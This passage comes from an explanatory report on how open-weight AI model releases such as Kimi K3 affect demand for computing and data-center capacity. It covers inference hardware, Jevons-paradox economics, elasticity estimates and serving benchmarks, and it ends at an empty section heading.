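# Open-weight AI models and the demand for computing and data-center capacity

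## What open-weight models are and what they need in order to run

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers over vast amounts of text and other data until the model can predict text and then write it, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers controlled by the developer or its licensed partners, and users can access it only through those companies.

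Most well-known open-weight models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's criteria for open-source AI, although many writers call them "open-source". The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks not only for the weights but also for the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed neither the training data nor the methods when it launched its Kimi K3 model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The distinction matters little for computing demand, because a company can serve a model to customers with the weights and the code that runs them.

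Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Fine-tuning then adjusts the finished weights for a narrower purpose, and outsiders can do this when the developer publishes the weights. Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights, has counted more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Developers also retrain their own models on a much larger scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 after a further, substantially bigger round of training.

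Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and every request uses computing power. Providers measure and bill inference in tokens, which are units of text about the length of a short word.

The hardware needed for inference depends on two properties of the model. The total number of weights determines how much memory is needed, since the chips must hold all of them. The number of weights used to produce each token, known as the active parameters, determines the amount of arithmetic, which is roughly two operations per active parameter per token. The two numbers used to be the same, but most large open-weight models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into many small parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 such parts and uses 16 at a time. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104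 billion are active, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It therefore needs only as much arithmetic per token as a far smaller model, but its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each.

### Three ways to run a request

Suppose a law firm wants a 1,000-token summary of a 10,000-token contract and chooses Kimi K3.1 Pro for the job.

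The firm can send the contract to Moonshot's own service. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the summary costs about three cents. Reasoning tokens, the working text that many models write before they answer, would add to the bill. Moonshot owns or rents the chips. Closed models work much the same way, except that a developer may also license a cloud company to run the model, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google.

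Since November 4, 2026, when Moonshot published the weights, the firm has also been able to use an independent inference provider, a company that downloads the weights, runs them on chips it owns or rents, and sells the output by the token. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and tracks their prices, lists more than a dozen services offering K3.1 Pro, including Databricks, in its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, most of them serving open-weight models. More than 20 providers sold some of the same models, and because they all start from identical weights, they compete on price, speed and reliability. Moonshot does not see the firm's contract with the provider, and it earns nothing from the summary unless its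 license requires a payment.

A firm may reach the provider through a routing platform. The largest, OpenRouter, gives customers a single connection to hundreds of models and can pick a provider for each request by price or speed. It charges a fee of about 5 percent, and the providers run the models.

The last option is self-hosting, where the firm runs the model itself. A good desktop computer can run a small model, but K3.1 Pro would need a cluster of servers, which the firm could buy or rent. If the firm buys them, the contract never leaves the building. If it rents them, a cloud company owns the chips and usually charges by the hour, whether or not the firm is using them. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a provider operates the hardware for them.

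The choice between self-hosting and using a provider affects how many chips are needed for the same work. A chip has to read weights from its memory to produce each token, and a single reading can serve a batch of many requests. A provider with thousands of customers can fill those batches at most hours of the day, while a law firm's own servers would be idle at night. Utilization, the share of a chip's possible output that is used, is therefore likely to be lower under self-hosting. It is also harder to measure. OpenRouter publishes its traffic and a few providers announce their totals, but there is no public record of how much a company uses a model on its own servers.

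### How capacity is counted

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little more than two H100s because its peak speed is a little more than twice as high. The conversion leaves out memory, so it is a better guide to training than to inference, where reading the model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

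Electricity companies and builders measure capacity in megawatts instead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts including its other parts, and cooling and electrical losses bring the total to roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center can run nearly 70,000 H100s. The same data center could run fewer B200s, but they would provide as much computing capacity as more than 100,000 H100s. Computing capacity can therefore grow much faster than power demand, and converting a forecast of one into a forecast of the other requires an assumption about which chips operators will install.

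Demirer and colleagues write that an inference provider's capacity depends on its processors and the energy to run them. Using that energy requires a building with cooling equipment and a connection to the grid. Chips can arrive within months if the manufacturer has them available, and owners replace them after perhaps five years. A building takes a year or more to put up. A large grid connection may require new substations or transmission lines and can take longer than the building, but it then lasts for decades. Because these timelines differ, an operator may have chips but no power for them, or the reverse.

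Extra requests therefore first raise the utilization of chips that are already running, rather than leading directly to new construction. If the requests continue and cover their costs, someone orders more chips, which may go into a building that has spare power, and new power supply comes last.

### The line of releases and the gap to closed models

Meta did much to popularize open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. Alibaba released its Qwen models in many sizes, and in January 2025 another Chinese company, DeepSeek, drew worldwide attention with R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI followed in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models. The larger runs on a single H100 and the smaller on a consumer chip, according to an Artificial Analysis assessment that Willison (2025) quoted. The largest releases, however, have grown, from 405 billion weights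 in Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 drew so many users that its developer, Moonshot, stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn, and on December 1 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models of different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The open-weight models K3.1 Pro and Ergo had 337 and 323, levels that closed models had first reached 93 and 177 days earlier. Raschka compared only models that the public could use, so the lag behind the laboratories' unreleased models is longer. The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag using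 its own index. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average of four months for early 2026, though six to seven months in cybersecurity.

The gap looks wider on new and difficult tests. On the old version of Artificial Analysis' other measure, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 and the leader scored 58. Artificial Analysis (2026) then replaced several of the tests and moved 60 percent of the index to tests whose questions or answers developers cannot see. The leader again scored 58, K3.1 Pro fell to 46, and the best model whose weights were already public scored 32. Developers may have tuned open-weight models to the public tests, or the new tasks may be harder. The new version introduced the hidden material and the new tasks together, so the scores cannot separate these explanations. The gap also varies by task. K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on a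 test of work in a computer terminal, but scored barely half as much as the leader on a similar test built from scientific research. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 65 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models is only one factor in computing demand. Much paid work, such as translation or sorting documents, does not need the best model available, so an open-weight model can replace a closed one even if it is half a year behind. An open-weight model can also make it worthwhile to do a job that nobody would have paid to have a closed model do. These two outcomes have opposite effects on total computing demand.

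### What "contribution to demand" means

The contribution of open-weight models to computing demand is the difference between the computing the world uses now and the computing it would have used had developers never published the weights. Nobody can observe the second amount, and it cannot be worked out from the computing that runs open-weight models. Suppose the law firm used to process 100 contracts a month on a closed model that needed three units of computing for each, and then switched to an open-weight model that needs one. Its open-weight use rises from zero to 100 units, but its total use falls from 300 units to 100. If the lower price leads it to process 500 contracts instead, its open-weight use rises from zero to 500 units, and its total use also rises, from 300 units to 500.

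Open-weight models can also affect how much computing closed developers use. A closed developer that cuts its prices to keep customers may sell more tokens than before. It may also spend more on training to stay ahead, or less if cheap rivals reduce the revenue that would have funded it.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing weights serves to "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". This explains well why a company short of chips would give its model away, but not how the release affects demand for computing capacity. The outside providers' chips may have been idle, in which case use rises and capacity stays the same, or they may have been running another model. The providers may also buy more chips because the new model sells.

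The answer also depends on which releases we assume had not happened. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 closed while other developers still published their weights, many of its users could have turned to open-weight models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the total might hardly have changed. If every developer had kept its weights private, those users would have had only closed models, at closed-model prices. A regulator deciding about a single release needs the first comparison, while a utility planning for the next decade needs the second. Researchers on AI risk have met the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records wide agreement that an open-weight release should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning the change in risk relative to the closed models and other technologies that people already have. It also points out that nobody can recall all the copies of published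 weights, which rules out measuring a model's effect by withdrawing it.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Economic theory comes first because it explains when a cheaper or free input raises total use. Laboratory measurements then show how many chips and how much electricity a particular model needs for a task, and usage records show how many tokens people run and on which models. Studies of price changes and new models entering the market come closest to showing what would have happened otherwise, since they compare use before and after a change. Market events, such as the days after a major release, show how companies with money at stake responded, though other news also moves markets. Estimates of the open-weight share of world computing draw on most of this evidence, so they come last. They put a ceiling on the direct effect, because open-weight models cannot directly add more computing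 than they use.

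## Economic theory: when freely available models raise total computing

The total computing used for inference (C) is the number of tokens people use (Q) multiplied by the computing each token needs (c). An open-weight release can change both Q and c. Cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them, so Q rises. If the new model has a more efficient design than the models people used before, c falls. The net effect on C depends on how strongly people respond to the lower price and on why the price fell.

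The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic if this figure is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

### The Jevons condition

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, but cheaper power brought engines into new mines, factories, trains and ships, as Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) recounts. Economists call this extra use a rebound effect because it cancels part of the saving. A Jevons paradox is a rebound so large that total use of the resource rises.

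To see when this happens with AI, suppose providers compete so hard that a token sells for what its computing costs. If w is the price of a unit of computing, the price of a token is p = w × c. Users then spend p × Q = w × c × Q = w × C in total, so total computing rises and falls in proportion to spending as long as w stays fixed. A design that halves c also halves p, so spending and computing rise only if users more than double the number of tokens they run. For small changes, use must grow by more than one percent for each one percent fall in price, which means an elasticity above one. Demirer and colleagues state the condition in this form for a competitive market in which the price equals the cost of producing one more token.

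If the elasticity is ε at every price, Q is proportional to p^(−ε) and total computing is proportional to c^(1 − ε). A fall in c then raises total computing when ε is above one and lowers it when ε is below one.

For total computing to rise, the saving also has to reach users as lower prices. If a closed developer halves the computing per token but keeps its price, users have no reason to run more, so its computing falls by half however elastic demand is. Providers of open-weight models find it harder to keep such a saving, because a rival with the same weights can undercut them. An efficient design is therefore likely to cause a larger rebound if its developer publishes it.

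### When the developer's margin disappears

The price of a token can also fall with no change in the computing needed to produce it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a market in which open-weight models sell at cost and closed developers add a margin. The margin is larger when users are less sensitive to price and when the developer has a larger market share. The median observed gross margin was 73 percent of the price.

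If a developer with that margin published its weights, rival providers could host the model, and competition would push the price towards the cost of running it, 27 percent of the old price. Each token would still need as much computing as before, so total computing would rise in proportion to the number of tokens, which would grow at any elasticity above zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, well below the Jevons threshold, computing for inference would nearly double even though users would spend about half as much as before, because all of their spending would now pay for computing.

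*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight releases limit what closed developers can charge even if no customer leaves, because customers can now credibly threaten to switch. It cites China, where industry reports describe DeepSeek as the anchor for prices since early 2025. However, Zhang and colleagues found that list prices on OpenRouter barely changed in the eight weeks after DeepSeek's January 2025 releases. Any such limit on OpenRouter prices may apply mainly to the launch prices of later models.

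### A 90 percent price cut

Most price cuts mix the two causes. Let s be the share of the cut that comes from needing less computing per token, measured in logarithms because successive cuts multiply. For example, dividing a price by 3.16 twice cuts it tenfold, and each step counts as half. If the price falls by a factor of k, the number of tokens rises by a factor of k^ε and the computing per token falls by a factor of k^s. Total computing changes by a factor of k^(ε − s), so it rises whenever the elasticity ε is greater than s. The Jevons condition is the special case where s equals one.

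Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were 87 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores, so a 90 percent price cut is a reasonable example. A cut of that size raises use 3.2-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12.6-fold if it is 1.1. The table shows total computing as a multiple of its level before the cut.

| Source of the 90 percent cut | Computing per token | Total computing at elasticity 0.5 | Total computing at elasticity 1.1 |
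|---|---|---|---|
| All from efficiency | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Half from efficiency | 0.32 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| None from efficiency | 1.0 | 3.2 | 12.6 |

Within each column, every row has the same price and number of tokens, but total computing differs tenfold between the top and bottom rows. Prices and token counts alone are therefore not enough to work out how total computing changed.

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Removing a 73 percent margin divides the price by 3.7. For the price to fall tenfold, the cost of computing per token would also have to fall by a factor of 2.7, which makes s about 0.43.

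In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar range by a different method. They tracked what it cost to run models on fixed tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They assumed that providers sell open-weight models at close to cost, so they treated the fall in those models' prices as the part due to technology. After removing a 30 percent annual fall in hardware costs, they found that the computing needed for a given result fell roughly threefold a year. Measured in logarithms, this reduction accounts for about 70 percent of the total price fall on a test of graduate-level science and 48 percent on a mathematics test. Shrinking margins account for about 9 and 37 percent, respectively. The estimates are rough. For the open-weight models that offered the best value on the science test, the annual price fall could be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold.

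Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes nearly all of the fall in token prices to software and model design and none to hardware. But the software and design figure is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain, so it could include shrinking margins. Du also dates the shift from technology-driven to competition-driven price cuts to May 2024.

Cheaper hardware lowers the price of a token without changing the number of operations needed to produce it, so it affects computing like a cut in profit margins. Its effect on electricity use is smaller, because newer chips usually need less energy per operation.

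### How elastic demand might be

Researchers have assumed very different elasticities for AI. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing and electricity make up a small part of the value of an AI service. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts a figure above one, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) report that the closest measurements they could find, for rented cloud servers, range from about 0.5 to 1.2.

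The assumptions may each be right for different kinds of work. If a lawyer spends five minutes at $300 an hour checking the law firm's three-cent contract summary, the job costs about $25, and a 90 percent cut in the token price lowers that by about a tenth of one percent. The firm is very unlikely to order more summaries as a result. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues more generally that, for AI used to evaluate work, what matters is the full cost of a usable result, including integration and review. Tokens are a much larger part of the cost when a software agent works for hours unattended, so a price cut can change both what people do with agents and how they do it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, customers who face lower token prices choose longer reasoning and more tool calls, and so use more tokens for the same output.

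Some of the added use does not depend on price. A firm whose clients forbid it from sending contracts to outside companies cannot use a closed model at any price, but it can run an open-weight model on its own servers. That computing is new unless the firm would otherwise have used another in-house system.

The calculations so far also hold the price of computing fixed, which requires suppliers to add capacity as demand grows. *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting capacity to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027. While every chip is busy, extra demand raises the price of computing and displaces the least valuable uses, but total computing does not increase. Over a longer period, suppliers add capacity. If they offered one percent more computing for each one percent rise in its price, the 3.2-fold increase in the bottom row of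 the table would shrink to about 2.2-fold.

### Use that moves from closed models

Many of the tokens that people run on an open-weight model would otherwise have run on a closed one. Moving a token changes total computing only by the difference between what the two models need:

change in computing = new tokens × c(open) + moved tokens × (c(open) − c(closed))

Suppose again that the closed model needs three units of computing per token and the open-weight model needs one. Each token moved from the closed model saves two units and each new token adds one, so the total rises only if more than two thirds of the open-weight tokens are new. If the two models need the same amount, moved tokens make no difference and any new use raises the total. If the open-weight model needs more, the total rises even without new use. If one model writes more tokens than the other to do the same job, the comparison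 has to be per task.

Diversion also affects which elasticity the worked example should use. When one model becomes cheaper, some of its new tokens come from rival models, so demand for a single model is more elastic than demand for AI as a whole. Demirer and colleagues make this point about their own estimate, which is just above one and applies to individual providers of a given model. Using such an estimate in the worked example would count tokens diverted from rivals as new ones.

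### Training saved and training induced

Published weights save training only when they are used instead of training a similar model by an organization that had the money and the intention to train one, such as a large company or a government that wanted its own model. The law firm would never have trained a model, so its use of an open-weight model saves no training.

Open weights also make fine-tuning cheaper. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model in which greater openness lowers the cost of adapting a developer's AI model, and public code and design information also lower the cost of adapting a competitor's. Lower costs should lead to more adaptation. But a typical fine-tuning job needs a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model, so it takes a great many such jobs to equal one large training run.

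The effect on rival developers could be much larger, but theory does not determine its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a closed developer that stopped releasing new versions would lose 87 percent of its share of OpenRouter's market in a year. If every closed developer stopped, each would still lose about 41 percent of its share a year to the remaining alternatives. In their theory, those alternatives are open-weight models that keep improving at the usual pace. In their data, they also include free services and small models that the researchers could not match to test scores, so the 41 percent only roughly measures the competitive pressure from open-weight models.

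That pressure gives closed developers a reason to keep training. But in the same model, a stronger rival also reduces the profit a developer gains from each further improvement if the developer's version has less than about 68 percent of the market, as every version in the study did. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean proportionally more training, since developers make several versions from one large training run.

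Closed developers' margins also affect total computing because they help pay for training. If a developer spent its entire margin on computing for training, all the money from users would already go to computing, either for training or for running the models. Removing the margin would then raise total computing only if users spent more, so the Jevons threshold would again be one. If half of a 73 percent margin went to training and that training stopped, the threshold would be about 0.65. Closed developers also train with investors' money, so losing a dollar of margin may reduce training spending by less than a dollar.

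Hull and Sattath study a cryptocurrency proposal with the same structure. Bitcoin miners use electricity for calculations that have no other use. Under the proposal, they would do useful computing instead, and the mining reward would act as a subsidy that lowers the price of that computing. Useful computing would expand without becoming more efficient, while the electricity for the old calculations would be saved. When the reward is small relative to the market for useful computing, total electricity use rises only if demand is elastic. In one of their examples, the elasticity is three at the starting price and the reward equals a quarter of spending on useful computing. The price falls by a sixth, useful computing grows by half, and total electricity use rises by 20 percent. In the AI case, training paid for out of margins corresponds to the old mining calculations.

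### The dispute over Jevons and AI

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, brought Jevons into the AI debate in January 2025, after DeepSeek's low-cost models had sent technology shares down. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket". The economist Nouriel Roubini and energy analysts at Morgan Stanley took a similar view, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025). Microsoft sells computing, so it stood to gain if he was right. Nadella's prediction was also about use rather than computing, and use can rise threefold while computing falls by two thirds, as in the top row of the table.

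Several economists replied that whether the Jevons paradox holds has to be tested in each market. Planet Money reported that most economists who study energy find rebounds too small to cancel the saving. It also noted that food became cheaper as farming changed, but people did not eat enough more to keep farm workers employed. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) called it questionable, at best, that demand for AI would respond strongly enough for the paradox to hold. It added that DeepSeek threatened the monopoly-like profits that investors expected from AI. A price cut that comes out of profits hurts shareholders, but it adds more to inference computing than an equal cut that comes from efficiency. Philip Hanser, an economist quoted in Northeastern Global News' *What is Jevons Paradox?* (2025), expected DeepSeek's efficiency to bring some extra use but did not know whether it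 would offset the whole saving.

Some later writers assume that the elasticity of demand is above one. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), for example, asserts that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market by more than tenfold. Growth after DeepSeek's release cannot establish this, because AI use was already growing quickly.

Epoch AI argued more carefully in early 2025 that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that need less computing for the same result, raises spending on computing. It warned against relying on the analogy with coal and gave two other reasons. Better methods make a large training run more valuable, because the same computing now produces a stronger model. They also make AI services cheaper, so businesses use AI in place of other inputs, above all human labor. Spending on AI rises as a share of the economy if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers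 make that replacement, is above one. In the standard model, this condition is equivalent to a price elasticity above one.

Epoch AI pointed out that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year while spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold. Greater efficiency therefore does not necessarily reduce spending, but it may not have caused the increase, since models also became far more capable over the same years and investors came to expect more from them.

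Epoch AI also described how the pattern could end. US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of the economy in 2000 as computing became cheaper, and then fell as a share. People who already had a computer or a phone gained little from a second one. If AI stayed at the level of a chatbot, its market could become saturated in the same way, and better methods would then mainly reduce the amount of computing used. If AI could replace workers across the economy, the market would have far more room to grow, since wages make up about 60 percent of the US economy and computing hardware about 0.6 percent.

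*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more computing keeps improving their answers. Gundlach and colleagues' figures fit this view at the frontier, where the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose threefold to eighteenfold a year. But users stop paying when a slightly better answer is no longer worth the extra cost, which may happen early for routine work.

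Epoch AI's argument is about new methods, so it applies to an open-weight release only as far as others learn methods from it. DeepSeek described its methods when it published V3, the model on which it built R1. Epoch AI expected several of them to improve even the largest training runs, which would encourage other laboratories to train more. It expected much less of this effect from distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, because distillation mainly gives more people access to abilities that already exist. Moonshot withheld its training methods for Kimi K3, so rivals could learn the model's design from the published files but not how to train it.

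## Laboratory measurements: hardware, tokens and electricity per task

Moving a job from a closed model to an open-weight one changes total computing by the difference between what the two models need. Anyone with enough chips can measure what the open-weight model needs. Outsiders can see a closed model's tokens, prices and waiting times, but not the chips it runs on or, usually, its size. The tests below therefore measure open-weight models in some detail and provide mostly inferences about closed ones.

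### Memory and the smallest possible server

All of a model's weights must fit on the chips, so the model needs a minimum number of chips however few people use it. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 should take up 1.4 terabytes, but Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded the published files in July 2026 and measured 1.561 terabytes. The compressed format also stores scaling factors for small groups of weights, and Nvidia's instructions for running K3 list only the 896 experts, which are small parts of the network, as compressed to half a byte per weight.

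With the extra 160 gigabytes, the weights alone fill 20 chips of 80 gigabytes, rather than the 18 in the simple estimate. They also would not quite fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Spheron, another cloud company, puts the shortfall at about 25 gigabytes, so the operator would need a second server.

| Chips | Combined memory | Can they run Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | No |
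| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes, on a single server |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes, though not an officially supported setup |
| 16 B200 | 3,072 GB | Yes |
| 32 H200 | 4,512 GB | Yes, in Nvidia's own instructions |

A server also needs memory for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. K3 therefore barely fits on eight B300s, even though its weights take up only two thirds of the memory, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several servers for production traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) concludes that few organizations could run the model at scale.

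Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, which together rent for $64 an hour. K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights, so the law firm from the earlier example would need a similar cluster to run it privately. Moonshot charges about three cents for one of the firm's contract summaries. To match that price, the firm would have to run more than 2,100 summaries an hour, day and night.

### Why sharing a server makes each token cheaper

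Chips can read a model's weights once for a whole batch of requests, but a mixture-of-experts model needs larger batches before this saves much reading. Each token passes through 16 of K3's 896 experts, and different tokens need different experts. If tokens spread evenly, a batch of 64 would use about 68 percent of the experts. The chips would read 38 times as many expert weights as for one token and produce 64 times as many tokens, so the reading per token would fall by only about 40 percent. A batch of 1,000 would use every expert. The chips would read 56 times as many expert weights as for one token and produce 1,000 times as many tokens, so the reading per token would fall about 18-fold. K3's design keeps arithmetic low for every provider, but it favors those with enough customers to fill large batches.

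vLLM's developers found that a single user of K3 received 111 tokens per second from eight B300-generation chips, or about 14 per chip. In a setup for many users at once, each chip handled more than 2,000 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and K3 checks them together, tripled the single user's speed to 331 tokens per second but still left most of the chips' capacity unused.

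Operators can also trade capacity for speed. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis ran K3 on B300s, using the kind of work that coding agents do. The firm's *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that each chip handled 7,855 tokens per second, input and output together, when every user received 30 tokens per second. At 200 tokens per second per user, each chip handled 2,027 tokens per second, and the cost rose from 8 to 31 cents per million tokens. Serving the same number of tokens at the higher speed therefore takes almost four times as many chips.

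The cost of generating tokens also depends on the type of chip. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, a million tokens cost $4.85 on H200s and $0.054 on GB300s at the same speed per user. At that speed, the H200s could handle only about one request at a time, while the GB300s handled about 48. After allowing for the chips' different hourly costs, each GB300 did the work of about 170 H200s. This comparison is unusually unfavorable to the H200, which operators can still keep busy with smaller models.

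Organizations that set up their own cluster may get far less from it. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on two servers with 16 B200s in total and kept 32 requests in progress. Each request had 8,192 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, roughly the size of the law firm's summary. The cluster produced 298 output tokens per second, or about nine per user, and completed about 520 requests an hour. More simultaneous requests and more careful tuning would probably have raised the total, but 32 requests at once is already a heavy load for most private servers.

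These speeds give a rough estimate of electricity use, because a B200 or B300 draws about two kilowatts at full load, including its share of the server and cooling. At that power, Lambda's cluster would have used up to 60 watt-hours per request, about as much as a laptop uses in an hour or two. At the 6,083 tokens per second per chip that SemiAnalysis measured at a moderate speed per user, the same number of tokens would take about one watt-hour. Batching explains only part of the difference. Lambda sent random text that the servers had never seen, while coding agents keep resending long inputs, and the server can reuse its earlier work on them. Newer hardware also saves electricity. SemiAnalysis found that GB300 systems handled up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Nvidia's previous Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to Converge Digest. That figure is the best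 case, so it is unsuitable for planning a whole fleet.

When a model is spread over many chips, they can be busy with a request but do little arithmetic because they have to exchange data. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 arrangements of chips, networks and ways of dividing the work. Communication took 89 percent of the time on average. The slowest arrangement took almost 16 times as long as the fastest for the same work, so two operators with equal numbers of chips may have very different capacities.

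All these tests use a steady load, but real traffic rises in the morning, falls at night and jumps when a new product becomes popular. A provider has to own or rent enough chips for the busy hours, and its average cost per token depends on how many of those chips it can keep in use the rest of the time. Throughput benchmarks measure the capacity of a full server but not how often servers are full.

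### Chips reserved for rarely used models

Alibaba's cloud division runs a service called Model Studio, which offers thousands of models, including the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the company's own figures for 167.6 million requests to 779 of these models, which ran on about 30,000 chips. The least popular 94.1 percent of the models received 1.35 percent of the requests but tied up 17.7 percent of the chips. Those roughly 5,300 chips each handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second on average, while a chip that serves one popular model can handle several requests per second.

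Requests for different models cannot share a batch, so the obvious remedy is to let several models take turns on a chip. If the chip has to finish one request before it loads the next model, this helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are M models, requests for each arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and each request takes T seconds. The expected number of models with a request in progress is then

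M × (1 − e^(−λT))

Using figures from their service, Xiang and colleagues calculate that 47 of 100 models are active at any moment if each model receives a request every 27 seconds and each request takes about 17 seconds. The service would need about 47 chips to handle fewer than four requests per second in total.

The Aegaeon system switches models between tokens rather than between requests. It can pause one model halfway through an answer, produce a few tokens with another, and return to the first before its user notices a delay. Making this practical required cutting the time lost to each switch by 97 percent. In tests, one chip could serve up to seven models. Alibaba then used the system for more than three months on several dozen models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and the number of chips needed fell 82 percent, from 1,192 to 213. The chips were Nvidia H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's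 *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Alibaba Cloud says it has since deployed the core technology in Model Studio.

The 82 percent saving applies only to the models in the trial. If Alibaba achieved the same saving on all its rarely used models, it would free about 15 percent of the 30,000 chips. The popular models would still need spare chips for bursts of requests. Very large models would also be harder to pool because they take longer to load. K3's weights are more than ten times as large as those of a 72-billion-weight model at two bytes each, and their loading time is correspondingly longer.

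Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and each variant kept available may occupy a chip even if it produces hardly any tokens. Open-weight models can therefore increase the need for chips by more than their share of tokens would suggest. Pooling removes much of that extra need at a large cloud company, but it doesn't help a law firm that runs its own server so that it doesn't have to share hardware with others.

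### The same weights from different providers

The theory of price competition assumes that inference providers sell the same product. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* by sending the same questions to different providers of six open-weight models, three times over 43 days. They blocked the routing platform from sending failed requests to another provider.

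Across providers, prices for the same model on the same task differed by a factor of up to 8.8, and response times by up to 68. Nearly every provider gave correct answers on easy tasks such as classifying text, but the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics ranged from 40 to 75 percent across 11 providers. In another test, one provider's copy of that model did almost as well as the others on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

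Providers can compress the weights further than the developer did, limit the length of an answer, or use different software, and any of these can change the result. Neither the advertised level of compression nor the price reliably predicted accuracy. The median correlation between price and accuracy was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Higher prices came with greater speed in all 21 comparisons of a model on a larger test. This fits SemiAnalysis' measurements, since a provider that fills larger batches can charge less but makes its users wait longer.

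A token from one provider may take several times as much chip time as a token from another, even when the weights are the same. A low price may reflect an efficient operation, a slow service or a degraded model. If users have to ask again because the answer was wrong, each finished task takes more computing, even though the tokens are cheap.

Even the larger tests used only 100 to 150 questions per provider, so differences of a few points mean little. The cheapest provider that met the researchers' standard for accuracy and reliability changed in 4 of 17 cases within 13 days, mostly because providers left, limited their traffic or recovered from faults. The study shows that providers differ, but not how much real traffic goes to the poor ones, which customers can leave if they notice bad answers.

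### How many tokens a job takes

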